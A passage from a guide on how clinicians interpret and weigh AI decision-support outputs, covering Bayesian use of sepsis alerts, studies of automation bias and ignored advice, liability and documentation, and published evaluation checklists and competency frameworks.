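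To compare the man's risk with her threshold, the doctor needs one figure that combines her estimate with the alert. Suppose the tool has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.83, as the second Epic sepsis model had at Michigan. Of 1,000 patients whose risk she would put at 10%, 100 have sepsis. The tool raises an alert for 60 of them and for 153 (17%) of the other 900. So 60 of the 213 patients with an alert have sepsis, or 28%. Of the 787 patients without an alert, 40 have sepsis, or 5%.

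Bayes' rule gives the same results for any starting estimate:

odds after the result = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a result is how common it is in patients with the disease divided by how common it is in patients without it. The ratio is 0.60/0.17, or 3.5, for an alert and 0.40/0.83, or 0.48, for no alert.

| Doctor's own estimate | Risk after an alert | Risk without an alert |
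|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 28% | 5% |
| 50% | 78% | 33% |

If a doctor thinks the chance of sepsis is about 50% and no alert appears, the chance is still about one in three, so the doctor shouldn't relax.

Michigan's figures include the easy cases, so specificity is probably lower among patients a doctor is unsure about. An alert for one of these patients should therefore raise the doctor's estimate by less than the figures suggest.

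### When doctor and tool rely on the same findings

The calculation also assumes that the alert adds information the doctor hasn't already used. The doctor put the man's risk at 10%, above the hospital's average of about 4%, partly because of his fast pulse. The pulse may also have triggered the alert, in which case multiplying the odds counts it twice.

Suppose that among patients with a fast pulse, the tool raises an alert for 80% of those with sepsis and 65% of those without it. If 100 of 1,000 such patients have sepsis, the tool raises an alert for 80 of them and for 585 of the other 900. An alert therefore raises the risk from 10% to only 12%, and its absence lowers the risk to only 6%. This changes the decision, because a risk of 28% is above the doctor's threshold for antibiotics and 12% is below it. If the tool used only facts she had already weighed correctly, the alert shouldn't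 change her estimate.

If the tool shows a percentage, the doctor can again ask how much its information overlaps with hers. Suppose she estimates a 10% risk of sepsis, a well-calibrated tool shows 23%, and 5% of all patients have sepsis. If both estimates used the same facts, a sensible combined estimate lies between 10% and 23%. If they used entirely separate facts, each is additional evidence that the patient's risk is above average, and the combined risk is about 39%.

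Doctors seem to overlook the overlap when an AI prediction already uses a test result they have seen. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) surveyed 372 Danish general practitioners about imaginary patients who might have a urinary tract infection. In three of the cases, each doctor saw a urine dipstick result and an AI prediction that agreed with it. The researchers told some doctors that the AI had already used the dipstick result and told the others that it had not.

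With one set of accuracy figures in the survey, two separate positive results multiply the odds of infection by 2.8, while an AI result that already includes the dipstick multiplies them by 2. A 30% risk of infection would rise to 55% in the first case and 46% in the second. The doctors changed their estimates by about the same amount in both cases, even though a reminder of the overlap appeared on every screen. They were also more likely to prescribe antibiotics when they saw a redundant positive dipstick result beside the AI result.

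Clinicians can list the reasons for their own estimate and cross out any that the tool also uses as inputs. If few remain, the alert should change their estimate very little.

### Following wrong advice

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would notice that a tool was wrong if they saw what happened to each patient. They recruited 105 doctors online for one experiment and 118 for another. Each doctor saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, one at a time. Labels, supposedly from an AI system, described half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

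The labels were wrong. In the first experiment the drug worked equally well in both groups, and in the second it had no effect in either.

| | Experiment 1: "high" | Experiment 1: "low" | Experiment 2: "high" | Experiment 2: "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients whom doctors treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
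| Doctors' rating of the drug, 0 to 100 | 70 | 51 | 68 | 47 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In both experiments the doctors treated the "high" patients more often and thought the drug worked better in them. In the second, they also believed that a useless drug worked.

In the first experiment, the doctors' own choices made the labels look right. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover but only about 14 of the 30 "low" patients, because doctors gave an effective drug to fewer of the "low" patients. A doctor who treated 27 of the 30 "high" patients also had only three untreated ones for comparison. Someone who nearly always follows a tool will see few of the cases that could show it is wrong.

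It was reasonable for the doctors to trust the labels at first, because they knew nothing else about the patients or the disease, and the instructions didn't mention whether anyone had tested the AI system. Doctors on a ward have more information to check a label against, but they seldom learn the outcome of each decision within seconds.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to ordinary work. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then to do so again two weeks later with an AI prediction beside each image. In each round, the experts worked under time pressure for half of the images. They were more accurate overall with AI, but at a rate of about 7%, they abandoned a correct assessment because of a wrong AI prediction. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it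 made the resulting errors larger.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number after seeing it. A common measure is the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between the advice and the first estimate. If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI predicts 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. The study used a statistical model for the same purpose. The AI's prediction influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure.

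If the expert and the AI are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the best policy is to average their estimates, which gives the AI a weight of half. Giving it the same weight when it is badly wrong does harm. Experts relied on the AI less if they had more experience or had been confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so confidence after reading the advice is poor evidence of having checked it.

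### Rejecting good advice

Clinicians also lose accuracy by ignoring tools that are right. In the main part of the Danish survey, each doctor judged six patients before and after seeing a test result, which came from a dipstick for some doctors and an AI tool for others. The researchers gave both tests the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (60%). The dipstick changed doctors' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and the AI by 7.6 points less. The AI was largely ignored by 34% of doctors, compared with 7% for the dipstick.

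Doctors made particularly poor use of negative AI results. With these accuracy figures, a positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative one cuts them to a third, so a negative result should change the estimate more. Doctors gave negative results this extra weight when they came from the dipstick but not when they came from the AI. They were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick result.

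Some caution was reasonable, because the AI also used the patient's medical history, part of which the doctors had already considered. But doctors in the same survey ignored such overlap even when the screen pointed it out, so distrust is a more likely explanation. Those who ignored the AI more often mentioned scepticism or a lack of transparency. The survey used imaginary patients and appeared as a discussion paper without peer review.

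Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often the same doctors rejected correct advice and how often they followed wrong advice. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 written questions. They then saw an LLM's answer with its sources and could change their own. In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the LLM was right, and the physician accepted the correction in 110 of them (64%). In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong, and the physician rejected the wrong advice in 31 of them (65%).

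| Policy | Correct decisions out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Ignore the LLM | 521 (71%) |
| What the physicians did | 608 (83%) |
| Always follow the LLM | 644 (88%) |
| Follow it only when it is right | 692 (94%) |

The physicians did much better with the LLM than without it, but they would have done better still by always following it. Nobody could perfectly carry out a policy of overriding the LLM only when it is wrong, but that policy shows how much good judgement could add.

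Physicians relied heavily on whether the sources seemed to support the LLM's answer. When the LLM was right and they were wrong, they accepted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought a source supported it, and in 34% if they did not. When the LLM was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer in 92% of cases if no source seemed to support the LLM's, but in only 35% if one did. Checking sources is still worthwhile, since the LLM was right more often when a source supported its answer. However, the questions came from public collections and each had a single correct answer, which patients' problems rarely have.

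Trials with general medical cases show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a second trial by the same group, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer, and they were not clearly better than GPT-4 alone. In the study by Wu and colleagues, some doctors with access to AI never consulted it, and those who did scored higher. Since the doctors chose whether to consult it, better doctors may simply have been more willing to do so.

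Clinicians are sometimes right to reject advice that a benchmark counts as correct. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary-care physicians reviewed an AI's suggestions. They adopted some, mostly in hospital and specialist cases outside their usual work, and few of the resulting changes were harmful. The physicians had to consider appointment times, money and what could wait until the next visit, while the AI could list every textbook test without weighing those constraints.

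### Whether doctors should override by default

Most doctors seem to favour their own judgement. The review *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* found 18 studies in which 64% to 86% of respondents said that physicians who disagreed with an AI should rely on their own judgement or ask a senior colleague. But a JAMA article, described in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, argues that keeping a human in the loop may make care worse, because AI alone could outperform doctors who use it. Two of its authors are a venture capitalist and the head of a health technology company, so they may have a financial interest in the answer.

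The dermatology results are evidence against overriding by default. Of the 219 decisions that only the physician or only the LLM got right, the LLM got 171 (78%) right. An experiment on sepsis treatment gave nearly the opposite result. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that recommends how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. Using the records of 6,928 patients, they estimated that the tool's recommendations were better overall than the treatments doctors had chosen. But this advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as those where reasonable treatments varied widely.

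The researchers then gave 228 US critical-care physicians up to six complex cases each. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment.

| | Best-rated treatment chosen |
|---|---|
| Physicians without advice | 47% |
| Physicians shown one recommended treatment | 56% |
| The same physicians, if they had always followed it | 32% |

The difference between 47% and 56% was not statistically significant, so the tool may not have helped, but the physicians did far better than they would have by obeying it. They chose the exact treatment it recommended in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% when they had no advice, and did so about as readily when the advice was poor. It helped that they often responded to poor advice by choosing a treatment one step away from it, such as a little less fluid, because these choices were much more often the best ones. A few wrote that disagreeing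 with the tool had made them think harder about the patient.

Two other ways of presenting the advice were meant to leave physicians more freedom. Physicians who saw two or three options to consider chose the best treatment 48% of the time, and those who saw options to avoid chose it 43% of the time. Neither format was clearly better than no advice, and some physicians found it frustrating to see several conflicting options.

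Requiring doctors to override recommendations as a general rule would have helped patients like those in the sepsis cases and harmed patients like those in the dermatology questions, while requiring them to follow recommendations would have done the reverse. It makes more sense to show doctors how well the tool has performed in patients like theirs and require them to judge each recommendation. If the tool does better than doctors in such patients, doctors need a specific reason to override it, such as a wrong input or a fact the tool lacks. If nobody has tested it in such patients, the doctor's own assessment should carry more weight.

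### Withholding uncertain predictions

One proposed remedy for automation bias is selective prediction, in which the tool hides outputs that are likely to be wrong and leaves those decisions to the clinician. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2026) with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. For each of three possible causes, the clinicians decided whether to give its usual treatment. They judged three cases without AI, then six more with it. One group saw all the predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

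| Decisions where the model's prediction was wrong or withheld | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatment. But clinicians still missed 42 of every 100 needed treatments, about the same as the 41 they missed when they saw the wrong predictions and more than the 31 they missed when no AI was involved.

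Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that nothing was wrong, although each had ticked a box to confirm that the model's prediction for the condition could be positive or negative. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the comparison was too small to be conclusive.

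The experiment also tested selective prediction under easier conditions than a hospital would provide, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A real tool has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. A clinician who sees "no prediction" should treat that condition as untested and assess it from the beginning. In acute respiratory failure, missing a needed treatment can do more harm than giving an unnecessary one, so a hospital needs to know the rate of each error before it turns on such a feature.

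### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Nothing works without the doctor* found in interviews from 2022 that a large proportion of physicians made their own full assessment first and then used the tool's recommendation to question it, while others started from the recommendation.

The most direct test is a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*. Doctors received the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, and neither was clearly better than AI alone. This supports consulting the AI but only weakly supports insisting on a particular order.

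Deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't prevent automation bias. The physicians in the dermatology study and the pathologists had all given their own answers first, and some still abandoned correct ones. But the first answer made the change visible. A doctor who has written down "10%, probably pain" can see that she raised her estimate to 28% only because of an alert, and can ask whether the alert deserves that much weight.

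*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports that what clinicians tell a model can make its advice better or worse. This is another reason to leave that first answer out when asking an LLM a question.

### Training

A systematic review, *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, includes a call to train physicians in handling disagreement with an algorithm. Two doctors who disagree can explain their reasoning to each other and may find a mistake, but an algorithm can't fully justify its result. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of advice on X-rays, suggests that physicians practise on cases selected to show a tool's strengths and weaknesses. A hospital could draw these cases from its own records, including some where the tool was confidently wrong and some where it was right and most doctors were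 wrong.

None of the experiments above randomly assigned clinicians to training or no training, so they can't show that training works, but they do hint at what to teach. The Danish doctors knew the AI's sensitivity and specificity and still gave its negative results too little weight, so supplying the figures isn't enough. They may have handled the dipstick better because medical schools teach doctors how to interpret such tests. Columbia DBMI also describes research in which experienced primary-care physicians resisted wrong AI advice better than medical students did, apparently because they could compare the AI's explanation with what they already knew.

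A good trial of clinician training would measure how often clinicians accept correct advice as well as how often they reject wrong advice. A course that only made them more suspicious would lead them to reject more of both, and patients could be worse off.

A trial of a recommendation tool needs to last long enough to show how clinicians' use of it changes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Users might learn when to trust a tool, or they might stop checking its recommendations or start ignoring them. Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and withdrawing the tool at different times for different clinicians. Comparing new users with long-standing ones would show the effect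 of habit, and comparing clinicians who have just lost the tool with those who never had it would show whether their own skills had declined.

### Liability and what to document

In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US boards that license and discipline doctors, adopted a policy that holds physicians responsible for how they use AI in patient care. Under the policy, physicians should be able to explain why they followed an AI's recommendation and should document their reason for departing from one. The policy guides medical boards but does not decide malpractice cases.

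European law also leaves much of the responsibility with the clinician. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, reviewed the legal literature and the law of the European Union and Italy. They conclude that in most legal systems a clinician who uses AI must still exercise independent judgement. A court would ask what a reasonably competent practitioner would have done with the information and resources available at the time.

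Doctors can face liability whether they follow a recommendation or override it. A doctor who follows an obviously implausible output without checking it may be negligent. Once guidelines recommend a well-tested tool, a doctor who unreasonably refuses to use it could also face criticism. The manufacturer may share the blame if the tool fails despite proper use, and so may the hospital if it introduced the tool without local testing, training or enough staff. Santangelo and colleagues add that a right to override means little if staff have no time to use it.

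Fear of liability may also influence doctors' decisions, though none of the doctors in the Danish survey mentioned it when asked what they had considered. Denmark compensates injured patients without assigning blame to individual professionals, so American doctors might well answer differently.

The record can be short. The hospital's software can store the tool's version, inputs and output, along with the time, so the clinician only has to add the relevant findings, the reason for the decision, and when someone will reassess the patient. For the man with the fast pulse, the doctor might write: "Sepsis alert 14:10. Pulse 112, no fever, pain poorly controlled, abdomen soft. Sepsis possible, pain more likely. Cultures and lactate sent. Antibiotics held pending lactate; review at 15:00."

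Such notes also let a hospital check whether its doctors override the right alerts. The hospital can compare how often sepsis was present after overridden alerts and after followed ones. If the two rates are about the same, the doctors are not distinguishing true alerts from false ones. The share of overrides that were correct is a less useful measure because it can be high even when doctors override at random. If only 13% of alerts are correct, random overrides would be right 87% of the time.

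## Published checklists, professional guidance and competency frameworks

Researchers, professional bodies and governments have published many checklists for judging clinical AI, but few are meant for clinicians deciding whether to use a tool. Evans, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, found 32 documents with structured advice on building or evaluating decision support derived from patient data. Of these, 15 dealt mainly with how to do the research, 12 with how to report it and 5 with how to appraise it.

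### What each document is for

Authors use reporting guidelines to decide what a paper should contain. The main ones for clinical AI are TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI, DECIDE-AI, CONSORT-AI and TRIPOD-LLM, and each covers a different kind of study. People who review published studies use rating tools, such as PROBAST+AI, APPRAISE-AI and the ChAMAI checklist, to judge how much to trust the results.

Guides for practising clinicians are usually less technical. A 2019 guide by Liu and colleagues helps doctors read a machine-learning study. *A clinician's guide to understanding and critically appraising machine learning studies*, by Al-Zaiti, Alghwiri and colleagues, does the same with ROBUST-ML, a checklist for finding bias. In 2021, Scott, Carter and Coiera published ten questions about whether a tool is ready for routine care. Later guides include Australia's AI Clinical Use Guide and the American Medical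 Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025), which is built around model cards. The newest is Ballard's *An “EASIER” Framework for Evaluating AI Tools* (2026), published in a journal of the American Academy of Family Physicians.

| Document | For whom | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Authors | Studies that develop or test a prediction model |
| STARD-AI | Authors | Studies of diagnostic accuracy |
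| DECIDE-AI | Authors | Small, early studies of a tool in patient care |
| CONSORT-AI | Authors | Randomised trials |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Authors | Studies of large language models |
| PROBAST+AI | Reviewers | Risk of bias in studies of prediction models |
| APPRAISE-AI | Reviewers | Quality of a study, as a score |
| ChAMAI | Reviewers | Quality of a medical machine-learning paper, item by item |
| Guide by Liu and colleagues; ROBUST-ML | Clinicians | Reading a published study |
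| Ten questions | Clinicians | Whether a tool is ready for routine care |
| AMA guide | Physicians, purchasing staff | Reading a model card and questioning the vendor |
| EASIER | Family practices | Which tools to adopt and which to avoid |
| AI Clinical Use Guide | Clinicians | Using AI in patient care |

Several of these documents are recent. TRIPOD+AI replaced the 2015 TRIPOD checklist, and PROBAST+AI updates a 2019 tool. STARD-AI, TRIPOD-LLM and PROBAST+AI all appeared in 2025, after Evans and colleagues finished their search. A new study that cites only the 2015 version of TRIPOD followed an outdated checklist.

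The documents also differ in how their authors arrived at the advice. Most formal reporting guidelines came from large, structured efforts to reach agreement among experts. Others rest on literature reviews, small panels or the authors' own experience, and the government documents that Evans and colleagues reviewed contain no explanation of how they were developed. Even wide agreement among experts about what matters doesn't show that patients do better when a hospital follows the advice.

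A clinician can use a reporting guideline as a list of what to expect in a paper. DECIDE-AI, for example, requires authors to describe the clinicians who used the tool in the study and recommends that those clinicians be representative of the tool's typical users. It also suggests measuring how users' performance changes as they learn the tool. A ward manager could check whether the participants were specialists with weeks of practice or nurses like her own staff.

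### Why full reporting does not make a model good

Suppose the developer of the invented sepsis score adds antibiotic orders to its inputs and publishes a paper that names the four hospitals, the years, the billing code used as a label and every input. The paper also explains how the developer handled missing lactate results and gives the AUROC with its confidence interval. It could satisfy every item on the reporting checklist even though the tool would still give many of its alerts after a doctor had begun to suspect infection.

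Full reporting does help here, because a reader who sees antibiotic orders in the list of inputs can spot the problem. But a badly reported model may still be a good one, so incomplete reporting leaves the model's quality unknown.

Evans and colleagues note that researchers may use a reporting guideline as a guide to method when no methods guide exists. This is risky because a developer can satisfy the guideline without consulting a clinician. None of the 12 reporting guidelines they reviewed requires expert clinical input, and 5 contain no recommendations about practitioners. The guidelines mention clinicians mostly as users. Clinical input can matter during development. For example, a doctor or nurse could have told the sepsis developer that staff order a lactate test when they are already worried.

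None of the 32 documents suggests involving practitioners in preparing the data or in monitoring a tool after its release. The omission is strange, since nurses at the University of Michigan were the ones who complained about the surge in sepsis alerts in 2020.

### How rating tools work, and why raters differ

Rating tools go further than reporting guidelines because the reviewer has to judge whether the choices described in a paper were sound. With ChAMAI, a reviewer marks each requirement as adequately addressed, needing minor revisions or needing major revisions. These marks are worth 2, 1 and 0 points for high-priority requirements, and half as much for the rest.

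Suppose a scored checklist has 10 high-priority requirements worth 2 points each and 10 others worth 1 point each. A study whose only fault is an unsuitable outcome label would score 28 out of 30, or 93%, even though the wrong label can make the whole model useless. PROBAST+AI avoids this problem by having reviewers judge each area of a study separately, as low, high or unclear risk, instead of adding up points.

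Scores also depend on the reviewer. If a second reviewer thought six of the high-priority requirements needed minor revisions, the same study would score 73%. A hospital with a pass mark of 80% would accept the study after the first review and reject it after the second. Judging each area separately doesn't remove this difficulty, since reviewers may disagree about whether a missing detail means "unclear" or "high" risk.

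A committee that wants to use such a tool can have two members rate the same few studies independently and compare their ratings before discussing them. They can measure agreement beyond chance with Cohen's kappa, which also works for doctors who label charts. If the members often disagree about one item, they need a clearer rule for it before anyone relies on the total score.

Ratings apply to a study rather than to the tool it tested. A low risk of bias means the result is believable, even if it shows that the tool performs badly. The same tool can also have one sound study and several weak ones.

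### The ten questions

Scott and colleagues wrote their questions for clinicians to ask a tool's developers, vendors and local advocates. They don't expect clinicians to master the statistics, and accept that some answers will need help from a data scientist. The table gives each question in short form, and the last column compares it with the checks clinicians need in practice.

| Question | Information needed | What is missing |
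|---|---|---|
| 1. What is it for? | Clinical task, patients, setting, and whether users helped to design it | The time span of a prediction |
| 2. How good were the training data? | How the developer selected patients, handled gaps and assigned labels; fit with local record formats | Whether the label reflects illness or access to care |
| 3. Were there enough data? | Amount of data and the reason for choosing it | The number of patients who had the outcome |
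| 4. How well does it perform? | AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and PPV; internal and external tests | Calibration plots and net benefit |
| 5. Will it work elsewhere? | Results in other places, and whether it needs adjusting to local data | How many local cases a test needs |
| 6. Can clinicians understand the output? | Display format, and any explanation of the result | Whether explanations help users notice errors |
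| 7. Does it fit the work? | When it appears, and the effort and training it requires | How many alerts staff can handle |
| 8. Has it helped patients? | Silent tests, trials and studies of cost | Whether a trial of an old version still applies |
| 9. Could it do harm? | Risks from outdated models, overreliance, overdiagnosis and cyberattacks | Which figures to monitor, and how often |
| 10. Does it raise ethical, legal or social concerns? | Consent, data ownership, liability, fairness and conflicts of interest | Local law, which differs between countries |

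Some of their examples show why a single good figure isn't enough. Software that looked for thyroid cancer on ultrasound images detected 92% of cancers in its original setting but 84% at other hospitals, with no change in specificity, so missed cancers doubled from 8 to 16 in every 100. Another model predicted postmenopausal women's survival from heart tracings and other information, but did worse than the old Framingham risk score, partly because it lacked important blood test results. A clinician can always ask whether a new tool beats the simple score it would replace.

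How a tool displays its results also affects how useful it is. Pathologists searched lymph nodes for breast cancer faster when software highlighted only the most suspicious parts, but more slowly when it showed its raw prediction for every region.

The checklist's advice on performance figures is its weakest part. Scott and colleagues prefer an AUROC of at least 0.8 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.5. Sepsis Watch would meet the AUROC cut-off but not the precision-recall cut-off at the community hospitals where researchers evaluated it. The area under the precision-recall curve depends heavily on how common the outcome is, so no single cut-off makes sense for every condition. The AUROC cut-off is no safer, since Epic's original sepsis model met it at Michigan only when researchers included its late scores.

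The checklist also includes no measure of calibration, although it mentions the danger of poor calibration and recalibrating a tool with local data. A clinician who asked only for the listed measures could therefore approve a clot score whose stated risks were twice the true ones.

The questions date from 2021, so they suit scores and image findings better than written advice from a language model. They don't cover omissions, invented statements or citations that don't support a claim, but a clinician can add checks for these under the question about harm.

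Scott and colleagues tried the questions on a review of studies that compared imaging software with clinicians. They found that many had shortcomings on almost every question. They acknowledge that this did not test the checklist on any one product. It also could not show whether clinicians who use the checklist choose better tools than those who don't.

### The AMA's guide

The AMA wrote its guide with physicians from a group of 21 specialty societies and updated it in February 2026. Its five parts cover the tool's use and users, its data, its risks, its performance, and its place in daily work. Each part has baseline checks, warning signs, and more detailed follow-up questions for the vendor. A warning sign does not necessarily rule a tool out, but it is a reason to ask more questions.

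The warning signs are the most practical feature because they help a physician notice what a vendor has left out. One is the word "validated" with no mention of whether the test was internal or external. Another is a claim of "no notable biases" without results for separate patient groups. A third is a description of the data that doesn't separate the number of patients from the number of images or readings. If a vendor reports 50,000 scans but they came from 5,000 patients with ten scans each, the data cover far fewer people than the total suggests.

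Examples from the specialties help physicians apply the general questions. A dermatologist should confirm whether a skin-cancer tool works on the scalp, hands and mucous membranes as well as on other skin. A family doctor who uses a score for the risk of hospital admission needs to know whether its developers used data from older people with several illnesses, from children or from everyone. Emergency departments may accept more false alarms from a triage tool to miss fewer critical cases.

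According to the guide, many American radiology imaging tools only move urgent scans up the radiologist's list or send a notification. They don't mark anything on the image, and their output is not a diagnosis. A doctor who treats an unflagged scan as normal is using the tool for something it wasn't meant to do.

The guide also explains what a tool's regulatory status tells a physician:

- "FDA-cleared" means that the agency found a device substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The manufacturer doesn't always have to test it clinically.
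- An exempt device is one that the FDA regulates but does not review before it goes on sale.
- A De Novo authorisation is for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device with no equivalent on the market.

The AMA considers cleared tools likely to be safe but still wants physicians to check them carefully. That caution is sensible, because showing that a tool is equivalent to an older product doesn't show that either one helps patients.

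Unlike the ten questions, the AMA's guide deals with generative AI. Its questions for physicians include whether anyone has assessed the tool's accuracy and when the tool is more likely to produce incorrect or fabricated information. The guide is also better on updates, since it covers who approves a new version and how clinicians learn of it. But it has the same gap on calibration as the ten questions. Its examples of performance measures are sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, none of which measures calibration or the share of alerts that are correct.

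The AMA doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, so two physicians could give the same answers in the guide and reach different decisions. A model card supplies many of the answers, but physicians may have to get more answers directly from vendors once the federal requirement for such cards ends.

### Competency frameworks

Competency frameworks list what clinicians should know and be able to do. Educators use them to plan courses and examinations. In 2023, Russell and colleagues proposed six domains for health professionals who use AI tools:

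1. basic knowledge of AI;
2. its social and ethical implications;
3. the use of AI during encounters with patients;
4. evidence-based evaluation of tools;
5. analysis of how a tool affects the workflow;
6. continued learning and improvement in the use of tools.

Most of the questions in the guides above belong to the fourth and fifth domains. The third domain is easy to overlook. A doctor may understand a 14% risk but be unable to explain to a patient what it means or how much the tool contributed to the decision.

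Later lists overlap with this one but divide the subject differently. *A Competency Framework for Medical AI Education* has six dimensions, adapted from a general UNESCO framework. One is the ability to interpret and apply AI-supported decisions while preserving autonomy and human oversight. It also draws on UNESCO's domain for designing AI systems, which few clinicians need to do on a ward. The Society of Teachers of Family Medicine's *AI/ML in Primary Care Curriculum and Online Courses* has the more practical aim of helping learners use AI responsibly and take part in decisions about it.

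The AMA and the Digital Medicine Society have published a list of responsibilities instead of skills. According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, physicians must maintain patients' trust, apply clinical judgement, help to shape new models of care, ensure that technology is used safely and fairly, and prepare the next generation of physicians. A single doctor can do the first two, but ensuring that a hospital's software is safe requires access to its test results and some power to turn it off.

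*What the AI era doctor should know* combines proposals for teaching medical students and sorts them into seven domains, with 37 competencies and 170 groups of learning objectives. The reviewers also checked how many objectives remained when they excluded editorials and opinion pieces.

| Domain | Groups of objectives | Remaining without opinion pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and foundations | 49 | 44 |
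| Critical appraisal | 33 | 24 |
| Clinical applications | 30 | 25 |
| Law and regulation | 17 | 13 |
| Professionalism | 15 | 12 |
| Ethics | 13 | 8 |
| Research and innovation | 13 | 11 |
| Total | 170 | 137 |

Theory has the most objectives, and 10% of them come only from opinion pieces. For critical appraisal, which includes judging tools, the share is 27%. These figures count proposals, and teaching an objective that appears in many papers may not make doctors better at their work.

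Theory also came first in a smaller review, *AI in the Health Sector* (Gazquez-Garcia, Sánchez-Bocanegra and Sevillano, 2025), which screened 2,457 articles and included seven. Six of the seven named AI fundamentals as an essential skill, and only three named the evaluation of tools. Seven papers are too few to show that evaluation matters half as much, because if one more had named it, its share would have risen by over ten percentage points. The distinction between the two skills is also unclear, because the review describes fundamentals as more about assessing accuracy and reliability than about programming or mathematics.

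*AI Competency* sets out four steps in developing competencies: list them, design training to match them, choose ways to assess learners, and decide what counts as a pass. Much of the work on AI competencies has concentrated on listing them, although some educators have begun to develop courses and assessments.

The later steps require educators to be specific. An examiner cannot mark "evaluates AI tools critically" as it stands, but could give students a tool's sensitivity and specificity and the local frequency of the disease, and ask what share of its alerts will be correct. For a harder question, the examiner could provide a validation study with a faulty outcome label and ask whether students would recommend the tool.

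### What researchers have measured

Garvey, Thomas Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Considering Clinician Competencies for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Tools*, looked for studies that had measured clinicians' competence with AI. They screened 3,476 records, read 109 papers in full and included four. They most often excluded papers for not addressing users' competence. Many of these had compared a tool with clinicians instead of studying clinicians who used it.

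Even the four studies reveal little about how well clinicians can judge a tool. Two tested software that helped doctors read knee scans or photographs of the retina. The other two tested software that summarised patients' records, one for doctors preparing to see new patients and one for handovers in intensive care. The researchers measured whether clinicians worked better or faster with the tool, or asked them about it in a questionnaire. A doctor could do well in such a study simply because the software was right.

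Only two of the studies reported how many clinicians took part, 12 in one and 10 in the other. Only one mentioned any training. None described what the clinicians had learned about how developers built and tested the tool, the information most checklists depend on.

The search's limits make the evidence look somewhat scarcer than it was. Garvey and colleagues included only studies in English from US settings, and their search ended in 2020. A single reviewer screened each record. They also excluded studies confined to professions such as physiotherapy or radiography. But the evidence would still look scarce unless a broader search found a great many more studies.

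Researchers have since added lists of skills and a smaller number of experiments. The best experiments, such as the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, measure how often physicians accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Such results show how well clinicians judge a recommendation about one patient, but not whether they could read a model card and decide whether their ward should use the tool.

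To test that directly, researchers could give clinicians the documents for ten tools, five of which had failed a careful local test, and randomly assign half of the clinicians to use a checklist. A useful checklist would lead its users to reject more of the five bad tools without rejecting more of the good ones. The same experiment could include hospital committees.

### What each role needs to know

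The knowledge a person needs depends on the decisions they make. The AMA designed its guide partly to give clinicians, technical staff and purchasing teams a common set of questions. It also describes an ethical framework for medical AI in which clear roles for developers, health systems and physicians are central to putting the framework into practice.

| Role | Needs to know | Decides |
|---|---|---|
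| Every clinician | The tool's purpose and excluded patients; its main inputs; how often it is wrong locally; how to report a fault | Whether to act on this output for this patient |
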